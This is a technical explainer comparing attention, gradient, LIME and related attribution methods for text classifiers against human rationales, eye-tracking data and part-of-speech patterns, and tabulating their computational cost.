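When two methods highlight different words in the same review, researchers can compare both with human evidence. There are three kinds, and only human rationales come from directly asking people which words they would pick.

Human rationales are the words that annotators mark as justifying a label. The annotators don't see any model's scores, so researchers can use the same annotations to test any number of methods. In a preference study, people see two heatmaps of the same text and choose the one that explains the prediction better. They may well accept highlighted words they would never have marked themselves. Eye-tracking records where readers look and for how long, not which words they consider important. Readers can look longer at a word because it is long, rare or confusing.

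### Scoring a match

In a human rationale, annotators either mark a word or leave it unmarked, while a method gives each word a number. Average precision is a common way to compare the two. For each word the annotators marked, precision is the share of marked words among that word and all the words the method ranked above it. Average precision is the mean of these values.

Suppose the text is "a dull and pointless film" and the annotators marked "dull" and "pointless". One method ranks the words as "dull", "film", "pointless", "and", "a". Its precision is 1/1 at "dull" and 2/3 at "pointless", so its average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. Another method ranks "film" and "and" ahead of "dull" and "pointless". Its precision is 1/3 at "dull" and 2/4 at "pointless", so its average precision is 0.42.

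A perfect ranking scores 1, but even the worst possible ranking of these five words scores 0.325, and random rankings average 0.59. These last two scores are high because the annotators marked two of the five words. A score of 0.5 would be poor for this text but excellent for a long review with few marked words, so the score of a random ranking is always needed for comparison. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over all texts in a dataset.

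### Attention, gradients and LIME on the same model

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought seven datasets with human rationales into one format so that researchers could test explanations on all of them. Annotators marked whole sentences in most of the datasets, shorter passages in the movie reviews, and single words in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with rationales.

The annotators didn't fully agree with one another. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER. Evidence Inference has no κ because DeYoung and colleagues did not collect repeated annotations for it.

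The words people mark also depend on their instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two sentences contradicted each other. If the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, they were allowed to mark words only in the second. A method that highlights the first sentence of such a pair therefore gets a lower score, even if the model relied on that sentence.

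For five of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues passed the text through BERT and then an LSTM with a single attention layer. For two others, whose texts were too long for BERT, they used ordinary word embeddings instead. The attention scores are the weights of that single layer, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments, not the weights inside BERT. The table shows how well each method's scores match the words people picked, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

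| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | What a medical trial found | 4,761 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports a claim | 327 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
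| MultiRC | Whether an answer is correct | 303 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 28 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention scores highest on five of the seven datasets, and DeYoung and colleagues conclude that it agrees better with human rationales. But its lead is large only on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, and those two results look suspicious, with gradients and LIME doing no better than chance.

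The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of the marked tokens found so far. If a method gave all tokens the same score, the curve would have only one real point, where the whole text is selected. The precision there is the share of tokens that annotators marked, which is roughly the score of a random ranking. Software commonly adds a starting point with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. The area under a straight line between the two points would be (1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507 for Evidence Inference and (1 + 0.074) / 2 = 0.537 for BoolQ. Attention scored 0.506 and 0.525. So the attention weights may have been almost equal across thousands of tokens, which would give a high score without singling out any tokens. This doesn't prove that ties are the cause, but it is a good reason not to rely on the two results.

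On the other five datasets, the mean score is 0.379 for attention, 0.368 for gradients and 0.367 for LIME, compared with 0.328 for random scores. Attention is slightly ahead on three datasets and LIME is clearly ahead on two. On FEVER, both attention and gradients do slightly worse than random. These differences are too small and inconsistent to conclude that any of the three methods generally picks the words people pick.

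### What an untrained network scores

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared more attribution methods on more types of model, but it left out attention, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. It is still useful here because it shows how much explanations can match people's word choices even when the model has learned nothing.

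They used e-SNLI, movie reviews from the same collection as ERASER's, and tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral. On each dataset, they trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short runs of neighboring words. They also used five untrained copies of each network, with random weights. Their scores explain the correct label, even when the model predicted another one.

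The table shows the MAP on e-SNLI, where random scores reach 0.297. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the words in a limited number of random orders.

| Method | BERT, trained | BERT, untrained | CNN, trained | CNN, untrained | LSTM, trained | LSTM, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.255 | 0.600 | 0.339 | 0.502 | 0.410 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.580 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 0.389 |
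| Gradient × input, mean | 0.356 | 0.280 | 0.435 | 0.294 | 0.364 | 0.349 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.292 | 0.487 | 0.298 | 0.358 | 0.281 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.264 | 0.466 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.292 | 0.471 | 0.298 | 0.396 | 0.291 |

Gradients combined by the L2 norm matched people's word choices best on all three trained networks. For gradient × input, the norm combines the individual products and, unlike their sum, has no sign. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative gradients at each ReLU, did equally well with the L2 norm.

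Gradient × input did much worse when Atanasova and colleagues averaged the products instead. They suspect that averaging over many numbers smooths out the differences between words. That can't be the whole reason, because averaging hardly affected the plain gradient, which scored 0.614 on BERT. The sign probably matters too, because the averaged products can be negative. A word that counts strongly against the correct label then goes to the bottom of the ranking, even though an annotator might well have marked it.

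The most surprising result in the table is for the untrained LSTM, whose gradients scored 0.410, well above random scores and also above occlusion on the trained LSTM. An untrained network hasn't learned the task, so this match must come from something else, such as how the architecture handles word positions. For example, if an LSTM's output reacts most to the last words it reads, its gradients will favor the second sentence of each pair, where the e-SNLI instructions also lead annotators to put some of their marks. Atanasova and colleagues don't test this explanation.

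The gain from training is therefore more informative than the final score. For plain gradients on e-SNLI, the gain is 0.36 for BERT and only 0.09 for the LSTM. On the movie reviews, the LSTM's gradients scored 0.108 after training and 0.106 before, compared with 0.079 for random scores. Almost none of the LSTM's agreement with people on these reviews comes from what it learned, which isn't surprising because the trained LSTM classified them badly (F1 score of 0.57).

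Results on the other datasets were less uniform. For BERT, gradient × input with the L2 norm again did best, scoring 0.193 on the movie reviews and 0.774 on the tweets. For the CNN, LIME did best on the movie reviews (0.125) and the plain gradient did best on the tweets (0.816). Random scores reach 0.573 on the tweets because annotators marked about half of each tweet.

The two studies also disagree about LIME on e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues found that it matched the human rationales better than gradients did (0.513 compared with 0.416), while Atanasova and colleagues found the reverse on BERT (0.465 compared with 0.615). One of the models adds an LSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT, and small choices, such as whether to keep the sign of the scores, can also change which method ranks higher. Neither result is enough to conclude that one method is generally closer to human rationales.

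Even the random scores on the movie reviews differ between the studies, at 0.259 in ERASER and 0.079 in Atanasova and colleagues' study. This is probably because DeYoung and colleagues had annotators re-annotate part of the collection, marking all the evidence for the label, while the original annotators only had to mark enough to justify it. If a review calls the film both "dull" and "pointless" and an annotator marks only "dull", a method that picks "pointless" loses points for choosing an equally good word.

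### Choosing between two heatmaps

Mohankumar and colleagues asked 15 computer science graduates to compare the attention heatmaps of an ordinary LSTM with those of their Diversity LSTM, trained to keep its hidden states distinct. The researchers drew 200 texts from each of four datasets: Yelp business reviews, SNLI, pairs of Quora questions, and the simplest of the bAbI question-answering tasks. Three annotators judged each text, and the majority decided. Annotators could skip a text if they had no clear preference.

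The annotators saw the text, both heatmaps and both predictions. They chose the heatmap that explained the prediction better overall, the one that highlighted all the necessary words (completeness), and the one that highlighted only important words (correctness). The table shows how often they chose the Diversity LSTM.

| Dataset | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
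| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Quora | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

If few texts were skipped, even 62% is more than three standard errors above an even split, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM's advantage was much larger for correctness than for completeness. This fits with it putting far less attention on punctuation, which the ordinary LSTM often highlighted along with the useful words.

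The study compares attention heatmaps from two separately trained models, so it can't show whether people prefer attention to gradients, LIME or any other attribution method. That would require showing annotators heatmaps from different methods for the same prediction by the same model. People may have preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps because its attention is easier to interpret, or because the network relied on more sensible words.

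Mohankumar and colleagues also report how much attention falls on "rationales", which in their paper are chosen by a separate program rather than by people. The program learned to select a small set of words from which the model could still make its prediction. On average, the Diversity LSTM gave these words a 54% larger share of its attention than the ordinary LSTM did. This is some evidence about which words the models need, but it doesn't measure which words people would mark.

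### Where readers look

Eye-tracking studies usually measure total reading time, the total time a reader's eyes rest on a word, including return visits. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) found that reading times for English text correlate strongly with gradient scores but only weakly with attention. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in English, Dutch, German and Russian in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, and found that the weak result for attention depends on which layer the attention scores come from.

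They used recordings of people reading a novel, movie reviews, Wikipedia articles, textbook passages and single sentences. For each sentence, they calculated the Spearman correlation between average reading times and the scores from a BERT model, then averaged the correlations over sentences. Their attention-based scores came from the first layer, the last layer and attention flow.

These BERT models were all predicting hidden words rather than classifying text. To get gradient scores, Morger and colleagues hid one word at a time and took the L2 norm of the gradient of the correct word's logit with respect to each input token. The scores therefore measure how much a word helps to predict other words in the sentence, which can be a great deal even when the word is irrelevant to whether a review is negative.

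Last-layer attention again matched the readers less well than gradients did. But first-layer attention came close to gradients in most cases, and attention flow did about as well in models trained on a single language. The best correlations were around 0.8 for German and 0.5 for Russian, Dutch and the English novel. Morger and colleagues think the differences come more from the texts than from the languages, because the English and Dutch versions of the same novel gave similar results, while the English novel and the other English texts gave different ones.

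Word length correlates with reading time about as well as BERT's scores do. In German, the correlation between a word's number of letters and its reading time was 0.85. Readers take longer over long and rare words, and the models' scores also rise with length and fall with frequency. This may be partly because Morger and colleagues added up the scores of a word's tokens, so a long or rare word that BERT splits into three gets the sum of three scores. When they predicted reading times from the model's scores, adding length and frequency improved the prediction, so the scores don't fully account for either. A method's scores could therefore correlate fairly well with reading times without measuring anything about meaning.

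These comparisons now include newer models. For *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), researchers tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of responses to a prompt and chose the better one. They compared the readers' gaze with attention in BERT and RoBERTa, several versions of Llama, Mistral, Phi, and three reward models, which are trained to predict the response people prefer.

The layers where attention best matched the readers' gaze varied by architecture. The match was closest in the first layer of BERT-type models, which draw on words in both directions, and in the middle and upper layers of most models that generate text. BERT-type models also had higher correlations overall, even though the generating models are newer and far more capable. Training on human preferences didn't reliably improve the match, and the plain version of Llama 3.1 generally matched readers better than the version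 trained to follow instructions. The reward models matched readers more closely when they received the prompt along with the response, as the readers had.

To compare models, the researchers used the layer of each model that correlated most strongly with the readers. This tends to overstate the match, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. They also didn't compute gradient scores, so their results can't show whether attention or gradients match people more closely in these newer models.

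Reading time is also an imperfect measure of importance. Readers in *OASST-ETC Dataset* skipped about half of the words and spent slightly more time per word on the responses labelled as worse. A clumsy sentence can take longer to read without affecting which response the reader prefers.

### Right for reasons no person would give

All this evidence is about people, and the model may have used different words to reach the same label. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviewers in its training data mostly write "film" when they dislike something and "movie" when they like it. It correctly labels "a dull and pointless film" as negative because of the word "film". An explanation that shows this must rank "film" first. If it ranks "dull" and "pointless", the words people would pick, next, its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58, just below the 0.59 that random rankings average. A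 program that highlights negative adjectives without running the model gets the maximum score of 1.

The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined was usually right, partly because it relied on header words such as "Posting". No annotator would mark "Posting" as the reason a text is about atheism, so the explanation that revealed this reliance would have counted as a poor match with the annotators' choices.

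ERASER contains a more systematic example, using models that first select some words and then predict the label from those words alone, so we know which words each prediction came from. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues trained one version to select the words that annotators had marked, and another with only the labels. The two versions had similar F1 scores for the labels, 0.92 and 0.90, but the F1 score for the overlap between the selected words and the human rationales was 0.69 for the first version and only 0.38 for the second. The second version could classify nearly as well using words that people mostly hadn't picked. The part of the model that selects words sees the whole text, so some of those words may have worked as a code, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

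Comparing several methods on the same model doesn't solve the problem, because a closer match with people is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the same words people do. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that, as the newsgroup classifier showed. On ERASER's movie reviews, attention matched the human rationales far better than LIME did, but removing LIME's highest-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more than removing attention's.

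Atanasova and colleagues give a more modest reason for measuring the match: users will find explanations easier to understand if they resemble human reasoning. This is a reasonable claim about plausibility. A poor match can also be a useful warning, though it doesn't show whether the method has misrepresented the model or the model has learned something strange. For the newsgroup classifier, one could find out by deleting the headers and checking whether the predictions change.

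## Which parts of speech does each method favour?

A part-of-speech comparison needs only a tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, punctuation mark and so on, whereas rationales and eye-tracking data must be collected from people. Researchers tag the test texts, then either add up the scores that each class of word receives or count how many of the top-k tokens belong to it. They compare the result with how common the class is. For example, a class that makes up 10% of the tokens and gets 20% of the total score gets twice its share. A method that scored tokens at random would give every class about its share.

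Adding up the scores for each part of speech can give a different answer from counting the top-scored tokens. In "film was dull .", the full stop is one of four tokens and has 40% of the attention, 1.6 times its 25% share of the tokens. Punctuation makes up 100% of the picks if we count only the top-scored token, and 50% if we count the top two.

Text length can also distort the totals. Attention weights add up to 1 in every text, so a short text contributes as much attention as a long one but fewer tokens. Suppose one text has 5 tokens, including 1 full stop, and another has 45 tokens, including 3 punctuation marks. If attention were spread evenly within each text, punctuation would receive (20% + 6.7%) / 2 = 13.3% of the total attention, which is 1.7 times its 8% share of the tokens.

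### Punctuation and adjectives under attention

Mohankumar and colleagues added up the attention given to each part of speech over whole test sets. They found that punctuation received far more than its proportionate share in several test sets, and they give figures for three of them.

| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention, ordinary LSTM | Times its share | Share of attention, Diversity LSTM | Times its share |
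|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 2.6 | 3.1% | 0.3 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 10.5% | 34.0% | 3.2 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| Quora | 11.6% | 23.0% | 2.0 | 3.4% | 0.3 |

Text length might explain some of the ordinary LSTM's excess attention to punctuation, but not why the Diversity LSTM (trained to keep its hidden states distinct) differs, since both models process the same texts. On Amazon, even the Diversity LSTM gives punctuation a disproportionate share of attention.

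On the four sentiment datasets, the Diversity LSTM also gave adjectives 49% more attention on average than the ordinary LSTM. This is a relative rise, so a share of 20% would become about 30%. Much of it may be attention that no longer goes to punctuation. On Yelp, the share of everything except punctuation rose from 71.4% to 96.9%. If the proportions among the other classes had stayed the same, this alone would have raised each one's share by 36%, and by 31% on Amazon. The Diversity LSTM may well give adjectives extra attention beyond this, but less than the 49% figure suggests.

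*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compares attention with eye-tracking on two sets of sentences with sentiment labels. Attention and human readers both favoured adjectives, but the readers also favoured nouns and adverbs. On one set, attention focused more than the readers did on words that matched the label, such as negative words in negative sentences.

Few studies compare attention with attribution methods by part of speech on the same model. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) do so in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*. They trained BERT and an LSTM with attention to classify Yelp reviews, movie review sentences, and hotel reviews that were either genuine or written to deceive. For BERT, they averaged the classification token's attention weights over the 12 heads of the last layer. They then took the top words according to attention, LIME and SHAP, and measured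 how much the mix of parts of speech in each set differed from the mix in the whole test set.

The top words from LIME and SHAP were generally closer to the overall mix of parts of speech than those from attention, with some exceptions for both networks. LIME and SHAP were therefore usually less selective about part of speech. This doesn't make them better, since words picked at random would also match the overall mix. Determiners such as "the" were always under-represented among the top words. Other preferences depended on the task. Adjectives were more prominent in sentiment classification, and nouns were very prominent in the LSTM's attention when it classified hotel reviews as genuine or not.

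For one Yelp review about a burrito restaurant, a full stop was among the ten tokens with the highest attention scores in BERT. LIME's ten words for the same model included no punctuation, but this may be weak evidence about the model, because LIME's text software by default treats punctuation as a gap between words and never scores it.

### Six attribution methods on one model

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) asked whether attribution methods disagree because they prefer different classes of word. They trained DistilBERT on e-SNLI with ten random seeds, picked the copy whose scores varied least (F1 of 0.89), and explained its predictions for 9,842 sentence pairs. They took the four highest-scoring tokens from each pair because annotators had marked about four words on average.

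The six methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, two versions of Integrated Gradients, LIME, and Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking groups of tokens together. The table shows what percentage of the top four tokens were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") or punctuation. We calculated these percentages from the test statistics that Kamp and colleagues published, and rounded them.

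| Source of the top four tokens | Stop words | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 40% | 11% |
| Integrated Gradient | 38% | 9% |
| Integrated Gradient × input | 34% | 10% |
| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Human annotators | 20% | 1% |
| Plain gradient | 14% | 1% |

LIME, Partition SHAP and the plain gradient highlight much the same classes of word as people do, while gradient × input and both versions of Integrated Gradients highlight more stop words and punctuation.

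Kamp and colleagues checked the groups with chi-square tests, which measure how far the observed counts are from the counts one would expect if two methods had the same preferences:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The researchers compared each of the three methods in one group with the other three methods and the annotators, for a total of 12 pairs. They ran three tests on each pair, one for stop words, one for punctuation and one for the five parts of speech that annotators marked most often. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 25 of the 36 tests: 11 of 12 for stop words, 8 of 12 for parts of speech and 6 of 12 for punctuation. No difference within a group was significant.

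The tests are weaker evidence for the groups than they look. Treating each percentage as a count out of 100 tokens, with the usual correction for small tables, exactly reproduces the published statistics for stop words and punctuation, but each method actually picked 4 × 9,842 = 39,368 tokens. With that many tokens, the differences between the groups are almost certainly not due to chance, including most of those reported as insignificant. But some differences within a group are almost certainly not due to chance either, such as 14% stop words for the plain gradient and 20% for LIME. So the two groups summarise the table reasonably well, but methods in the same group don't share the same preferences.

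Kamp and colleagues describe the 10% for punctuation as a preference of Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. They doubt that it comes from the model, because nearly every pair contains two full stops whatever its label. They suggest that these methods may find the approximate location of an important word rather than the word itself. But two full stops in an average of 24.4 tokens already make up 8%, before counting commas. The two methods therefore pick punctuation about as often as a random ranking would, which is also what noisy scores would produce. The other methods pick it less often.

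The names of the two Integrated Gradients versions may also mislead. The standard formula already multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so "Integrated Gradient × input" is probably the standard method and "Integrated Gradient" is probably only the average gradient. Of the two, "Integrated Gradient × input" is closer to the human-like group, and it accounts for 6 of the 11 insignificant differences between the groups.

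Attention is not one of the six methods, so the study can't show where it would rank. The LSTM figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because they come from a different model and different texts, and they measure shares of attention rather than shares of top-four picks.

### "The" or "ships"

Of the six methods, gradient × input picked the fewest nouns and the plain gradient picked the most. Kamp and colleagues examined this difference in phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". They took 1,963 of these phrases in which both methods, as well as LIME and Partition SHAP, had picked at least one word. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient × input picked the determiner.

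Gradient × input sometimes picked the noun as well. It chose 60% of all the words in these phrases, which means it picked both words in about 20% of the phrases. It must therefore have picked only the determiner in roughly a quarter of them. In those cases, the two methods point to the same phrase, but a word-by-word comparison can count them as disagreeing completely.

Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods by syntactic span. A program split each text into short, non-overlapping phrases, such as "the ships" or "are unloading", and made each punctuation mark its own span. A method selects a span if it picks at least one of the span's tokens.

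They also replaced the fixed k of four tokens with a dynamic k that depends on the text. A token counts as important if its score is above the text's average and higher than the scores of both its neighbors. This usually selects separate peaks instead of several adjacent words from one phrase.

With dynamic k, the average agreement between two methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans, where 0.5 means no shared picks and 1 means identical picks. Both methods picked 22% of the tokens that either one picked, and 38% of the spans.

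Some of this increase is due to chance, because a text has only 15.3 spans on average, so two methods are more likely to pick the same one at random. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, which would still leave a larger gain for spans. But that estimate assumes four picks per text, and dynamic k selected up to 7.3 on average, depending on the method. They also compared each method with a randomly shuffled version of its own scores, which keeps the number of picks realistic. Averaged over the six methods, chance agreement is then 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Actual agreement is only about 0.03 higher in both cases, so the advantage of spans largely disappears.

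A stricter version of dynamic k works better. It selects tokens that score above the average of the positive scores alone, which gives 3.3 to 4.6 tokens on average, close to the human figure. LIME and Partition SHAP, which agree most, then reach an agreement of 0.81 for tokens and 0.83 for spans, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 for shuffled scores. Using spans again doesn't increase agreement relative to chance. Spans are still useful to a reader who wants to know which phrase mattered and doesn't care which of its words the heatmap highlights.

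### Layer by layer in BERT

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, applied Integrated Gradients to each of BERT's 12 layers. The model had to find answers to questions in passages from two datasets, SQuAD and DuoRC. For each layer, they treated the vectors entering it as the input, with zero vectors as the baseline, and counted the parts of speech among the five highest-scored words of the passage. The table shows the lowest and highest share of each part of speech across the layers.

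| Class of word | SQuAD | DuoRC |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns, names and numbers | 47–58% | 52–61% |
| Verbs | 9–14% | 8–14% |
| Adjectives | 10–13% | 8–11% |
| Stop words | 11–20% | 8–13% |
| Punctuation | 5–12% | 6–13% |

Ramnath and colleagues were surprised that punctuation and stop words each get about as much importance as verbs or adjectives, but they don't report how common each class is in the passages. In the three datasets of Mohankumar and colleagues, punctuation makes up 10.5% to 11.6% of the tokens. If the passages are similar, Integrated Gradients gives punctuation roughly its share here too. Stop words make up much more than 20% of ordinary English, so the method clearly ranks them low.

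The high share of nouns is probably due more to the task than to the method. About 80% of the words in the answers are nouns, names or numbers, and 26% to 44% of the top words lie within the answer. This may also be why stop words are much rarer here than in the Integrated Gradients results of Kamp and colleagues, where they make up more than a third of the selected words.

BERT's attention, by contrast, often goes to separators and punctuation. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator, which occurs twice in a text of up to 128 tokens. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens would give the two separators a combined share of only 1.6%. Some heads in the later layers put much of their attention on full stops and commas.

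These are averages over the attention from every position in the text, and individual heads can be far more specialized. In one head, 94% of determiners have their highest attention weight on the noun they belong to. A heatmap for a classifier usually uses only the weights from the classification token. In the last layer these were spread widely, with an entropy of 3.89, the same as for even attention over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues studied BERT before it was trained on a particular task, so a trained classifier's heatmap may look different.

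### Is attention to punctuation a fault?

Mohankumar and colleagues say that a plausible explanation should ignore unimportant tokens such as punctuation, but they suspect that their LSTM attends to punctuation because its hidden states summarize the whole context. If so, a high weight on the full stop may still correctly show where the model got its information about "dull". The drop in attention to punctuation in the Diversity LSTM fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

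Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence, in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, that some models store information at punctuation marks. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the vectors at certain positions to zero in one layer at a time. The vectors at the full stops and the question mark are necessary if accuracy collapses when they are set to zero, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when all the other vectors are set to zero.

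The punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. The result for the question mark needs some caution because it comes last in the prompt, and models of this type normally compute their answer from the last position. Its vector would then have to contain the answer in the late layers, whatever the token was.

The full stops are more informative. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from a sentence such as "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek's layer 4, the answer matched the sentence the vector came from about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% in the layers before and after. The effect also peaked in layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was negligible in Gemma. A full stop can therefore carry the content of its sentence, depending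 on the model and the layer.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best for determiners and punctuation and worst for nouns. The result shows what information the vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it. Removing punctuation from the input lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test with long texts. Text without punctuation is also harder to parse and unlike most of the training data, so the drop could have causes other than the loss of information stored in the punctuation tokens' vectors.

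BERT's separator seems to be the opposite case. Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the attention from separators goes to separators rather than to other words, so the separator probably doesn't collect information about the text for other heads to use. They also found that, from layer 5 on, the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to attention to the separator was very small, so small changes in that attention would hardly affect the output. They suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply, for example when a head that links objects to their verbs processes a word that isn't an object. This fits the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that the separator's vectors are short.

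A high weight on a full stop could therefore mean that the model gets a summary of the sentence from that position, or that it gets almost nothing. It could also mean that the mark itself matters, as an exclamation mark might in a review. The weight alone can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show that the explanation is unfaithful. The criticism is sound as a judgement of plausibility, since only about 1% of the words annotators picked in e-SNLI were punctuation.

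## How many forward and backward passes does each method need?

Reading attention weights takes almost no computation, while LIME may run the model thousands of times to explain one prediction. The table counts the passes for a text of T tokens and one label, with m steps for Integrated Gradients and N masked copies for LIME. The last two columns give the totals for T = 100, m = 50 and N = 1,000, in units of one forward pass (F), under two different assumptions about how much computation a backward pass (B) takes.

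| Method | Passes | Total if B = 2F | Total if B = 1F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1F (nothing extra if the software kept the weights) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1F + 1B | 3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 2F + 1B | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | mF + mB | 150 | 100 |
| Occlusion | (T + 1)F | 101 | 101 |
| LIME | NF, plus a regression | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Where the counts come from

The 1F for attention is the forward pass that makes the prediction anyway. Attention rollout needs no further passes, only some matrix multiplication. For BERT's 12 layers and a text of 100 tokens, multiplying the full matrices takes 11 × 100³ = 11 million multiplications. Starting from the classification token's row in the last layer and working down takes 11 × 100² = 110,000. One forward pass through BERT takes about 8.7 billion multiplications.

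A gradient needs a forward pass to get the output and a backward pass to get the slopes. How much computation the backward pass takes depends on which slopes the software computes. In the forward pass, a typical layer does one matrix multiplication, multiplying its input by a matrix of learned numbers. During training, the backward pass does two multiplications of the same size, so B is about 2F. One gives the slopes for the layer's input, which the layer below needs, and the other gives the slopes for the learned numbers, which training adjusts.

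An explanation needs only the slopes for the input. If the user tells the software to skip the others, B drops to about 1F. B stays slightly higher in a transformer because attention multiplies vectors that both depend on the text, so the software needs slopes for both. For BERT, counting only matrix multiplications, B is about 1.02F at 100 tokens and 1.10F at 512 tokens, the longest text BERT accepts.

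DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the text, one for the reference, and one backward pass for the multipliers. If several texts use the same reference, its forward pass only has to run once, so each further text needs 1F + 1B. Averaging the scores over R references, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with shuffled DNA sequences, needs (R + 1)F + RB, because the multipliers depend on the reference.

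Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each of its m points. With evenly spaced steps, the last point is the text itself, so the output for the text is already computed, and checking completeness takes only one more forward pass, for the baseline. Grad-SHAP needs the same number of passes as Integrated Gradients, with the number of random samples in place of m.

Occlusion runs the model once on the full text and once more for each token, with that token removed. Removing whole words or sentences instead of tokens reduces the number of passes. An article with 4,000 tokens in 200 sentences takes 4,001 forward passes token by token and 201 sentence by sentence.

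LIME takes one forward pass for each of its N altered copies of the input. For 100 distinct words and 1,000 copies, the regression takes roughly 1,000 × 100² = 10 million multiplications, about a thousandth of a single forward pass through BERT, so it adds almost nothing to the total computation.

According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), gradient methods need one or a few forward and backward passes, while methods that alter the input need a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to the number of features. This common rule of thumb fits the plain gradient and DeepLIFT but is misleading for Integrated Gradients, which can easily need more passes than removing each word of a short text in turn.

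### When does occlusion cost more than Integrated Gradients?

Occlusion takes T + 1 forward passes, and Integrated Gradients takes the equivalent of 3m if B is 2F. With m = 50 steps, the two methods need the same compute at 149 tokens, and occlusion needs more for longer texts. If B is 1F, they need the same compute at 99 tokens, so the 100-token text in the table is one token past the crossover.

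Occlusion and Integrated Gradients take the same compute at 149 tokens, but most texts are far from that length. For a 14-token sentence pair from SNLI, occlusion takes the compute of 15 forward passes (15F) and Integrated Gradients takes 150F. For a hospital record of 1,858 tokens, occlusion takes 1,859F and Integrated Gradients still takes 150F. LIME with 1,000 copies takes more compute than occlusion for texts of up to 998 tokens.

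Doubling the length of a text also roughly doubles the computation in each pass, or slightly more in a transformer. The total for Integrated Gradients then doubles too, if m stays the same, while the total for occlusion roughly quadruples.

Atanasova and colleagues measured the computation behind their explanations in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Their absolute figures can't be right as operation counts for BERT. They report about 54,000 FLOPs for the gradient on a 27-token text from e-SNLI, but one forward pass over such a text takes over 2 billion multiplications. The ratios may still be informative, so the table gives each method's FLOPs on BERT as a multiple of the plain gradient's.

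| Dataset | Average tokens | Occlusion | LIME | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 21 | 12 | 572 | 262 |
| e-SNLI | 27 | 12 | 4.4 | 331 |
| Movie reviews | 835 | 122 | 756 | 4,552 |

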